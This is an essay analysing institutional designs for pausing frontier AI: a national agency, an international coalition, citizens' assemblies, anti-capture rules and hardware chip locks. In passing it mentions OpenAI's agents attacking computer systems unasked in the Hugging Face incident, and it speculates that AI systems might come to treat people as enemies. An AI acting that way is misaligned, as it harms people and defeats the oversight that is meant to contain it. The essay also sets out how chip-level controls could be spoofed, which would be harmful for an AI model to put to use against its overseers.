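There are two legal ways around the problem. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down, or Congress could protect an agreement that officials supervise. In 2020 the government used an existing law of the second kind, the Defense Production Act, to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But both routes involve the government, so the companies would no longer be deciding alone. Without the government's help, the only clearly legal pause is one a company makes on its own, which achieves the least.

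OpenAI's leaders come closest to backing control by companies, since they want developers to agree on common limits. Sam Altman told an interviewer that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects to company control, replying that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and that whoever governs AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A company can choose to be transparent, but it is accountable to its shareholders, not to the public.

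### A national agency

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent evaluators would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or force its withdrawal. Fines for companies that broke the rules would be tied to their worldwide revenue and would rise with each offence. The government could use this power only against these four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

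Limiting the power to four dangers would not have prevented the order against Anthropic that same month, because the officials' stated reason was hacking, which is one of the four. The requirement for an outside assessment would have helped more, because the officials would have needed someone else's findings before they acted.

The comparison with aviation is loose, because an airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it as safe, whereas Amodei's outline appears to let a company release a model unless the government finds it dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that some researchers assume policymakers must show that a model is dangerous, while others want developers to show that it is safe. Either may be impossible with present methods. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledged that its tests could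 not certify a system as safe. An honest agency might therefore approve nothing if developers had to prove safety, and might have to approve almost everything if the agency had to prove danger.

Small companies would be exempt from the rules. Amodei's company says the rules should apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. At the rate used earlier, 1,000 H100 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in under four months. Together, those chips cost about $31 million in 2025, so a start-up could train a model above the compute threshold and remain exempt. Such a model would be well behind the frontier today, but in a few years, better training methods could make a model trained with the same compute much more dangerous.

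The United States already has the beginnings of an agency in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can test models but has no power of its own to block them. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

$84 million would not buy much in this industry. If CAISI matched the $400,000 that Karpf saw Anthropic offering for entry-level jobs, it could hire 210 people and would have nothing left for computers. The sum is also about a third of the $240 million that company A, in the earlier example, could profitably spend to make a favourable decision one percentage point more likely.

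Direct access to senior officials could matter as much as money. If CAISI's testers thought highly of Fable's safeguards in June, as Anthropic says, their opinion either didn't reach the decision-makers or didn't persuade them. Better access would help only in the first case. IFP does not recommend giving CAISI the power to block models. It warns against creating any regulator likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

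Amodei would also accept private evaluators that the government licenses and inspects. They could hire experts faster than a government office. But if each company chose and paid its own evaluator, the evaluators might compete to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage bonds.

An American agency could move quickly and would answer to an elected government, but it would have no authority over Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues think the agency could still slow those developers down, because they would have less to copy and steal. That would help for a while, but in his reply to Amodei, Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, other countries have to take part.

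### A coalition of states

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He would accept a deal based on either the MIRI draft or *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario his group published in the summer of 2026. In Plan A, countries coordinate before the United States has much regulation of its own, but Lifland and colleagues have since suggested that starting with domestic regulation may be better.

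In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research. They asked for the option to slow down rather than for a pause, and they didn't say who should control that option. One signer warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much more specific. It places a technical body below an American-Chinese executive council to authorise training runs and keep the list of permitted training methods. The body could also help expand the definition of dangerous AI activities as the technology changes. Its decisions could be worth a great deal to a company whose best method is awaiting approval. Since any council member can veto those decisions, a government could keep a foreign rival's method off the list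 without giving a technical reason.

Other powerful states could join the council later, but each new member with a veto would make it harder to approve changes. If each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a change, the chance that all of them support it is 81% with two members, 59% with five, and 35% with ten.

A small council, on the other hand, has a weak claim to speak for the world. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, and only the Americans could vote their representatives out. The other four fifths would have to obey rules on which their governments had no vote, or lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, which is a long time to expect other countries to accept those terms.

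Scholefield and colleagues would instead give the pause power to a network of national AI safety institutes. Developers could still train models above a compute threshold, but the institutes would audit the models and the developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada already had such institutes or something similar when the proposal appeared, but China did not. The network could so start with experienced staff, unlike a new treaty organisation.

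The institutes also belong to governments. The American member would presumably be CAISI, whose parent department sent the June order. Each institute would have a minister who could cut its budget, so a joint finding by all seven could be less independent than it looked. The UN's inspectors in Iraq had similar trouble because they relied on staff and equipment borrowed from governments.

Even honest countries can be too slow to keep compute thresholds up to date. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and all would need regular revision. Under one proposal, member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, developers can get about 20% more from the same compute between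 two-monthly reviews, but 200% more between yearly ones. Ministers can't meet every two months for decades, so in practice they would have to leave most revisions to the technical staff.

### A citizens' assembly

Most people affected by AI work for neither the companies nor the governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both. Hélène Landemore is a Yale political scientist who helps design such assemblies, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

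She and Tang think companies and countries want to slow down but don't trust one another to do it. They compare this to a stag hunt, a puzzle from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They would all rather share the stag, but they settle for a hare if they stop trusting the others to stay.

To see how much faith they need, suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other country slows down, slowing down is the better choice when:

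4 × *p* > 3

So each country will choose to slow down once it is more than 75% sure that the other will too, and nobody has to punish it for racing. Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who use the companies' definitions of risk, can't reassure a rival government.

Gan's model gives less reason for hope, because in it a country does best by cheating undetected while its rival pauses. Assuring the country that its rival has paused would make cheating more tempting. The disagreement is about how much a lead is worth. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, so he evidently thinks who is ahead matters a lot. If governments agree with him, they will need penalties as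 well as a trusted witness.

An assembly also probably couldn't be that witness. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, so they would be vouching for the inspectors. Members from China or any other authoritarian country would go home to a government that could punish them for what they had said.

Assemblies have a better record of judging what the public will accept. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and a year later voters agreed by about two to one. More than 200 assemblies have discussed climate policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race*. A global assembly of 100 people ran alongside the 2021 UN climate talks. Assemblies have less experience with AI, but in Snohomish County, near Seattle, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends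 discussing how their local government should use it. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposals after over 1,000 hours of combined work, or about 25 hours each.

Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. If organisers drew 40 Americans purely at random, supporters of a pause would have about a 6% chance of falling short of a majority. With 100 members, the chance would be under 1%. Bad luck in the draw is therefore a minor problem for a large assembly, though people who decline to take part could still skew it.

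Getting anyone to act on an assembly's proposals is harder. In France, 150 citizens spent about nine months drawing up 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three outright, and the law that followed weakened or left out many others. Weil (2026), in *Consensus Without Consequence*, sees a similar pattern in American assemblies. They improve public debate but often lack a champion in the legislature, and he thinks trying to bypass legislators sidelines the people who have to carry out the recommendations. Neblo, Esterling and Lazer (2026), in *From Participatory Experiments to Democratic Infrastructure*, would make assemblies part of existing representative institutions before trying larger ones, but a world assembly on AI would have no world legislature to join.

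The most serious objection is that whoever briefs an assembly can steer it. Suppose organisers ask 100 people how long developers should wait between models. If the members choose six months, the organisers could report that the public wants development to continue. But if the organisers had first asked whether anyone should build a more capable model, many members might have voted no. The choice of experts matters just as much, because most members will know little about AI beforehand and only a few companies know what their latest models can do.

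AI companies have already run their own public consultations. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* says that the companies set the agenda, often leave out the key questions, and don't have to follow the results. Some companies also filtered out people who knew nothing about AI, although AI will affect them too.

Landemore's plan for acting quickly would depend on the companies even more. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes that they use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, with slower human deliberation to correct the results later. Landemore concedes that chatbots are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries, and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. A company could influence such a consultation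 without bribing anyone, even by accident, through the way its chatbot summarised the answers.

Still, a lottery makes some kinds of corruption difficult. Nobody can spend years winning over the members beforehand or offer them a career in return for a favour, because nobody knows who they will be. Lobbyists would concentrate on the organisers and experts instead, which is one reason to watch the organisers closely and to let people who disagree about AI choose some of the experts. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants assemblies to be central to international AI governance.

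### Dividing the work

These bodies are good at different jobs, so the pause power can be divided among them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests asking an assembly which risks are acceptable, and later whether officials acted properly. The assembly should not investigate technical incidents, because that requires speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials would decide within limits the assembly had helped set.

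Suppose this arrangement had existed in June 2026, and Congress had passed into law an assembly's recommendation that officials could withdraw a model for up to a week if it gave users hacking help they couldn't get elsewhere. The Commerce Department could still have taken Fable offline that Friday night. But within the week it would have had to show that other models couldn't give the same help, and Anthropic's tests of eight other models would have been central to the case. A later assembly could have asked whether the officials had a good reason to act before they had evidence.

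In this combination, the agency can act faster than an assembly, and the assembly gives the agency's limits public backing that officials alone can't provide. A law that binds every American developer also removes the antitrust problem, because the companies no longer have to agree among themselves. A coalition could then extend the limits to foreign rivals. The companies could still stop their own work sooner without anyone's permission.

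Even if the bodies were combined, they could all be misled by one false record, because they all rely on the companies for information. If a developer hid a bad test result, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, the agency would misjudge the model, the coalition would set its limits too high, and the experts would unknowingly misinform the assembly. A body adds real protection only if it has its own way of getting information, such as inspectors with access to the original logs.

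Extra bodies can also cause paralysis. If a halt needed the consent of the agency, the coalition and an assembly, a company could keep training by winning over any one of them. Letting each body order a halt alone would avoid this, but a hostile government would then need to win over only one to shut down a rival.

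## What rules would make the body hard to buy, seize or stretch?

Lawmakers can make corrupting a pause body slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but they can't make the body incorruptible. Most of the tools for this have a long record in other fields. Nearly all of them have drawbacks, often making the body slower or less expert.

### A power to stop and nothing else

The simplest protection is to give the body few powers or assets worth capturing. Under a narrow mandate, it could inspect data centres and order work to stop, but it could not build, own or use frontier AI, keep copies of a company's weights, or take a share of anyone's revenue. Someone who captured the body could still use it to hurt a rival company, but not to take the rival's model. The ban on taking revenue avoids the International Seabed Authority's conflict of interest.

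In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch took the opposite approach, proposing that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work in the world. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that the authority had to lead the world in atomic research, or it would not recognise misuse. He added that if only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, the existence of any plant outside its control would prove a violation.

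The argument about visible violations applies to an AI pause even without public ownership. While all training above the limit is banned, any such training is a violation, but violations become harder to recognize once the body grants exemptions. Baruch's argument about knowledge is harder to answer. A body that builds no frontier models will understand them less well than the companies do, and the FAA's ignorance of Boeing's software shows how dangerous that can be. Still, embedded evaluators could supply much of the missing knowledge, and a body that built the world's best AI would be a more valuable target for capture than any company.

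A mandate also has to be hard to stretch. Officials can usually argue that a new action serves an old purpose, as the Commerce Department did in June when it cited a rule about military intelligence against Anthropic. A law that lists the body's powers therefore constrains officials more than a law that lists its aims, though the list can go out of date as a compute threshold does.

### Separate offices to find, decide and review

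Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress decided that the two jobs conflicted and gave safety to a new agency. Congress also made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, independent of the Department of Transportation. Because the board makes no regulations, it has none to defend and can freely criticise the aviation regulator, the FAA, but it also can't make the FAA follow its advice.

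A pause body could divide its work among inspectors who look for violations, a panel that decides what to do, national authorities that enforce the decision, and judges who hear appeals. Halting an innocent rival would then take help from several offices, but someone could still hide a violation by corrupting the inspectors alone, because the other offices would never hear about it. Duplication is therefore most important for the inspectors. Two or three separate inspectorates, each with its own access to the original records and free to publish its findings, would be much harder to silence than one, though they would cost more and let more people see trade secrets.

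The panel should publish its standards in advance and its reasons afterwards, so that outsiders can check for favouritism. But companies can prepare for a known test, and detailed reasons could reveal trade secrets. The Federal Reserve deals with a similar problem by delaying publication. It announces interest-rate decisions immediately, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. Training secrets would be worth little after five years. The delay would not help a company that a dishonest decision had already ruined, but officials would know that their words would eventually be published.

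### A fast order that runs out

In the United States, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without telling the other party, but the order expires after 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it or the other party agrees to an extension. A pause body could have a similar power to stop a company at once, provided it proved its case to an independent court within 14 days.

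Under this rule, the June order against Anthropic would have lapsed on 26 June unless Commerce had shown a judge its evidence. The company would still have lost two weeks of sales, so the law might also require compensation for a baseless order. That would discourage misuse, but it would make honest officials hesitate too. The law would also have to forbid a second order on the same facts, or officials could issue a new one every fortnight.

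Judges know little about AI and often defer to governments on national security, as two of the three appeal judges did in the Pentagon case. Putting the burden of proof on the body helps, because the court then strikes down an order if the official refuses to explain it.

### Terms, money and later jobs

Fixed terms normally protect officials from a government that dislikes their decisions, but a pause body in the United States probably couldn't have that protection any more. The law allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In 2025 Trump fired two of them because they didn't fit his priorities, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could.

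According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling's reasoning covers any agency that applies a law to private parties, for example by issuing rules or suing. An agency that ordered companies to stop training would be doing this.

Congress could still split an agency's powers, require the Senate to approve appointments, or require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. Because the president's party usually gets a bare majority of the seats on a commission, under a supermajority rule it would need a vote from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. A president who can fire members can also use a quorum rule to stop an agency from acting. The National Labor Relations Board spent most of 2025 without a quorum after Trump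 fired one of its members. If companies could train until the body stopped them, a few dismissals would end enforcement of a pause.

Presidents can't fire federal judges, which is another reason to let a court decide whether a halt continues. Congress might also put the inspectors under its own control, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But the Supreme Court listed investigating businesses among the powers that made the Federal Trade Commission an executive agency, so Congress might not be able to control inspectors who have a right to enter companies.

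Secure funding protects the body from anyone who would cut its budget to punish it. A levy of 0.5% on $100 billion of AI-chip sales, for instance, would raise $500 million a year, about six times what IFP wants for America's testing office. But the levy would raise less if the pause reduced chip sales, which would give the body a reason to want the industry to grow. A fixed sum would weaken that incentive. Even guaranteed money doesn't help if the person in charge won't use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without yearly approval from Congress, but in February 2025 its new acting director told the staff to stop work and declined to ask for the next instalment.

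A ban on joining an AI company after leaving the body would remove the most tempting reward for deciding in a company's favor. The ban would have to be long, because the lobbyists whom Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied could sell their connections for as long as their former employers stayed in office. The body could pay people while they waited. If it had 200 staff who each stayed five years, 40 would leave each year. Paying each of them $200,000 a year for two years would cost $16 million annually, far less than the $24 billion that one well-timed freeze was worth in the earlier example. A bigger problem is that many of the best candidates would never apply. The Federal Reserve's rule is a useful compromise. Its governors can't work for a member bank for two years after leaving, unless they have served a full term.

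### What central banks show

Central banks provide the best evidence that insulating an institution from politicians can work. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election, because growth picks up before inflation does. In the decades after the Second World War, rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation on average, and their economies grew no more slowly. Independence may not have been the cause, since voters who feared inflation may have wanted both. In Turkey, President Erdoğan wanted lower rates and dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation passed 80% in 2022.

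The Federal Reserve pays its own costs, and its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms. No president had removed one of its officials since its creation in 1913, according to the South China Morning Post's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. On the same day as its Trade Commission ruling, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay in office while she fought the dismissal.

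Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that the majority objected to removing Cook without prior notice or a later judicial check. Cook kept her job throughout the case, whereas José Bustani waited nearly 15 months for a tribunal to rule on his dismissal from the chemical weapons organisation. Officials of a pause body should, like Cook, have the right to stay in their jobs until a judge has heard the case.

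Cook's protection has limits. The Court noted that Trump could try again to fire her if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond. A government that can't fire officials can also still threaten to prosecute them. While Cook's case was pending, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the bank's chairman, which it ended in April.

An American pause body probably couldn't claim the Federal Reserve's exception. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority relied on a long tradition of central banking to place the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. Cleary Gottlieb thinks the exception may be unique (*Humphrey’s Executor Overturned*, 2026).

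The U.S. Supreme Court's argument against independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) still deserves an answer. The Court contends that when several people share power, the public can't tell whom to blame, and that agencies freed from the president often end up obeying Congress instead. Central banks are also hard to hold accountable. The Federal Reserve was slow to raise rates in 2021, inflation reached 9% the following year, and voters couldn't remove anyone responsible.

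A central bank's mistakes on inflation are easy to see because the government publishes inflation figures every month. A pause body's mistakes would be much harder to see. If it blocked a harmless model, nobody might find out, and if no catastrophe happened, it could take the credit whether or not it had prevented one. It therefore has a weaker claim to independence than a central bank does. Britain divides the work sensibly. The elected government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. For AI, legislators could set the acceptable level of risk and a date when the body's powers expire, while protecting the independence of the officials who decide individual cases.

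### The government's own projects

If the rules exempt state programmes, the government can stop every company and continue alone. Agencies also tend to supervise their own programmes poorly. America's nuclear safety regulator has no authority over the plants that made the country's nuclear weapons. The Energy Department oversaw those plants itself. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

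The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model, because its inspectors can enter military sites. But they mostly check that forbidden weapons are gone, whereas an army under an AI pause would keep thousands of chips running on lawful secret work. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that would report only whether a computing job was legal, and this might make inspections acceptable to generals.

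A domestic agency would struggle to apply the rules equally even if the law required it. After the June ruling, the US president, who commands the military's laboratories, could fire at will an official who ordered one of them to stop. A serious limit on state programmes would probably require foreign inspectors, and therefore an international agreement.

### Nine members, one in five corrupt

Voting rules can make a panel harder to buy, but they don't protect equally against every kind of corruption. Suppose organisers draw a panel of nine by lot from a large pool in which one person in five is corrupt, and all the corrupt members want the same result. If each member's honesty is independent of the others', the chance of at least *k* corrupt members is:

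P(at least *k*) = Σ C(9, *i*) × 0.2^*i* × 0.8^(9−*i*), for *i* from *k* to 9

Here C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from nine. For a corrupt majority, *k* is 5, and the sum is 0.0165 + 0.0028 + 0.0003 plus a negligible remainder, or about 2%.

Suppose the panel has nine members and needs seven votes to act. Seven corrupt members could force a decision, but three could block one, because only six honest members would be left.

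| Votes needed to act | Corrupt members can force action | Corrupt members can block action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |

Requiring a supermajority of seven votes instead of five makes it over 60 times less likely that corrupt members can impose a halt, but 13 times more likely that they can block a necessary one. Which risk matters more depends on what happens if the panel does nothing. Three corrupt members can keep companies training if starting a pause takes seven votes, or keep a pause in place if ending it takes seven.

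It is optimistic to assume that members are corrupted independently of one another. Suppose instead that three governments appoint three members each, that each government has a one-in-five chance of being corrupt, and that members vote as their government tells them. The chance of a corrupt majority rises from 2% to 10%. Under the seven-vote rule, the chance that corrupt members can force action rises from 0.03% to 0.8%, and the chance that they can block it rises from 26% to 49%. A random draw therefore helps only if the pool is varied. The organisers should also draw the panel only after a case arises, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe.

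The calculation also leaves out mistakes by honest members. On a real panel, two corrupt members could win a decision that needs five votes by misleading three honest ones.

### Baruch and the veto

A rule requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto. On the Security Council, a permanent member could block sanctions against itself. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. He thought a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, and he told the delegates that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately thought the no-veto clause "unrealistic".

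The Soviet Union replied five days later with its own plan. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, later condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, since the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but the Americans kept the talks focused on the veto.

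At the end of December, the UN's atomic commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. By early 1947 it had no prospect of being adopted, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of the US government's history of its atomic bomb project.

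Both sides had a reasonable case. Nobody can enforce an agreement against a country that can veto its own punishment. But the vote showed that Moscow had only one ally among the other 11 members. If it had given up its veto and the others had accused it of cheating, fairly or not, it would have been outvoted.

A better voting rule might not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the talks, was later certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Procedure matters only when the main powers want an agreement but don't trust each other to run it.

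If the United States and China reached that point over AI, each could keep a veto over new rules but lose its vote on whether it had broken existing ones. The two-member council in the MIRI draft couldn't work like this, because only a country's rival would then judge it. Members from other countries would have to hear the case.

### Keys to the chips

Computer chips could enforce an agreement without police action. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor, housed beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, that would block computations that broke the agreed rules. Several governments would hold secret digital keys, and the processor would accept new rules only if all of those governments had signed them, so no government could drop or rewrite the rules alone.

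Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and chips without a signed replacement would lock. This would ensure everyone installs the latest version, but it would also let a single key-holder shut down every large cluster in the world by refusing to sign. That key-holder could demand technology, money or an end to sanctions in return for its signature.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of key-holders extend the old rules. With five key-holders, a blackmailer would need two accomplices, but with three, two could still blackmail the third. If one signature were enough, nobody could blackmail anyone, but a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. It could explain the missing chips by saying they had been lost in transit.

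Another protection is a permanent set of fallback rules. When the main rules expired, small clusters and models already judged safe could keep running, so a blackmailer could stop research but not switch off the AI that hospitals rely on. Aarne and Petrie compare the fallback rules to a bill of rights, though they expect them to be very hard to build into early versions.

The key-holders would keep their veto over new rules, so the government least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could become. Replacing the veto with a supermajority would solve that problem, but other countries could then band together to slow down a type of chip that one country depended on. Major powers would probably refuse to join without a veto.

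None of this is ready to use. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Finke treats having shared keys as the favourable case and plans for an agreement without them.

### A sample design

An international agreement could combine these tools as follows:

1. The body may inspect and stop frontier AI work, but may not build, own or use frontier AI. The same limits apply to companies and armies.
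2. Three inspectorates have separate access to the original records, and any of them can bring a case.
3. Organisers draw a panel of nine by lot for each case, leaving out anyone from the accused country. Five votes can stop the work for 14 days.
4. A longer halt, of up to six months, needs six votes and the approval of two out of three independent judges.
5. Panel members and judges serve one long term, stay in post until a court has heard any complaint against them, and wait two paid years before joining an AI company.
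6. New chip rules need every key-holder's signature, but a majority can extend the old ones.
7. The whole arrangement lapses on a set date unless the members' legislatures renew it.

Suppose every inspectorate, panel member and judge independently has a one-in-five chance of being corrupt, and the honest ones never make mistakes. One corrupt inspectorate is enough to bring a false case, but all three must be corrupt to hide a real violation at the inspection stage.

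| What corrupt officials could do | 14-day halt | Six-month halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop an innocent company | 1% | 0.02% |
| Save a guilty one | 3% | 19% |

The short halt is fairly well balanced. The long halt protects innocent companies very well but fails against a real violator almost one time in five, because a corrupt group can block it at any of three stages. Letting five votes approve the long halt would cut that failure rate to about 13%, but would raise the risk to an innocent company from 0.02% to 0.1%. The change looks worthwhile if a forbidden model could do irreversible harm.

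One attack would defeat the design without corrupting anyone. Suppose country C discovers a flaw in the security processors that lets it run its own chips outside the rules while they still report lawful work. The inspectors pass on the false readings in good faith, so no case reaches the panel. If other countries find the flaw and propose a repair, C can refuse to sign it. Even if the repair were approved, C could prevent its own chips from applying it, while every other country's chips remained locked.

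Aarne and Petrie worry that the mere possibility of this could keep major states from joining. Their simple model shows how it could also tempt a member to cheat. Count a kept agreement as worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race as worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe as worth nothing. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating pays only when:

1.5 × 0.9 × (chance of winning after cheating first) > 1

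The chance of winning has to exceed 74%. If the agreement relied on inspections alone, the honest side could restart as soon as it discovered cheating, which would keep the cheater's chance of winning down. If chips were locked, the honest side would first have to unlock its own. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, although its collapse could set off a sudden race.

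The designers could add an emergency release that unlocked everyone's chips if the panel found that a member had broken out of the pause. But then anyone who wanted to end it would only have to convince the panel of a breakout that never happened.

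## Is a pause body that can be corrupted worse than none?

No set of rules makes a pause body incorruptible, so some critics would rather not create one. The economist Robin Hanson gave his reasons in *AI pause regs look risky* (September 2026). A month earlier, a researcher at Anima Labs known as antra had made a more pessimistic case to a supporter of pausing, who became warier of the idea and published the conversation as *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026).

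### Rules that have to keep growing

Hanson thinks "pause" is a misleading word because it suggests that researchers will soon learn to control powerful AI and that governments can then relax the rules. He sees little sign of this. If the rules last as long as regulators say they are worried, that could be a very long time.

Regulators would also have to watch more companies and countries as powerful AI gets cheaper to build or rent. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range from threefold to thirtyfold. A job that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years at the middle rate and $37,000 at the slowest. No clear line separates AI from other software, so Hanson fears that the agency could end up regulating most computing. It would also need to give orders to many governments,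 whereas existing global regulators can do little more than criticize.

His figure measures the cost of using AI. Part of the fall in that cost came from new, more efficient models, which a pause would delay. But the MIRI draft's limits would also have to tighten as training methods improved, so a pause would slow Hanson's problem but not remove it.

He also thinks regulation works best when it addresses things that have already gone wrong in a field that changes slowly. AI still changes fast, but regulators have had at least one failure to learn from since the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked. Finally, Hanson argues that people learn to control things by handling examples of them, so forbidding powerful AI would teach nobody how to control it. This is a good argument against freezing AI well below its present level, but a weaker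 one against a pause at the frontier, where researchers could keep studying the models they have. One of his readers added that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from careless mistakes, so companies could make use of extra time even without a breakthrough.

Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify a clumsy remedy, and he doesn't conclude that every pause would be worse than none. He thinks the main question is how bad this problem is.

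### "Eaten" by political operators

Antra's first objection is that well-meaning people would lose control of the rules, even if they prepared a careful plan. In a frightened country, "professional political operators" would take over the plan, string its authors along and abandon them when it no longer suited the public mood. Businesses threatened by AI would use the law to protect themselves. Antra thinks that committees do good work only on questions that are uncontroversial or out of public view, and that AI is neither.

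The second objection is that the rewards for breaking a pause would be too great. A country gains little from a nuclear weapon nobody knows about, but AI is useful even in secret. Few investors now fund small teams looking for more efficient methods, because they expect the leading companies to find them first. If a pause froze those companies, money and talent would move to places that inspectors couldn't see. Antra doubts that governments could stop the training of new models for more than three or four years before somebody broke the pause.

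Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) offers a way to check that figure. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the leader stands still, a hidden project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power draws level after:

months = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ *f*)

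A project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a frozen frontier in a little over two years. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A project with the remaining 1.5% of the leader's computing power would catch up in about four years, close to antra's guess. The forecasters expect it to take more than a decade for the hidden chips to give anyone a decisive advantage, but that is much harder than matching a frozen frontier. A secret team would also have fewer people and smaller experiments than the whole industry has had, so its methods would probably improve more slowly. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding a pause for a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

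Antra also thinks politics would make it nearly impossible to end a pause, a fear that *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* described in 2023. This could be true even if a pause can't last four years, because the law could stay in force while people secretly broke it, leaving only the developers who obeyed paused.

A more speculative objection is that AI systems would see a pause as hostile and start treating people as enemies. A commenter replied that existing systems would keep running and that they, like people, have reason to fear a more powerful AI with different goals.

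### When a weak pause does harm

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him. But he worried that campaigners might instead get a partial pause, which would stop only those who obeyed it, and he wasn't sure that this would be better than no pause.

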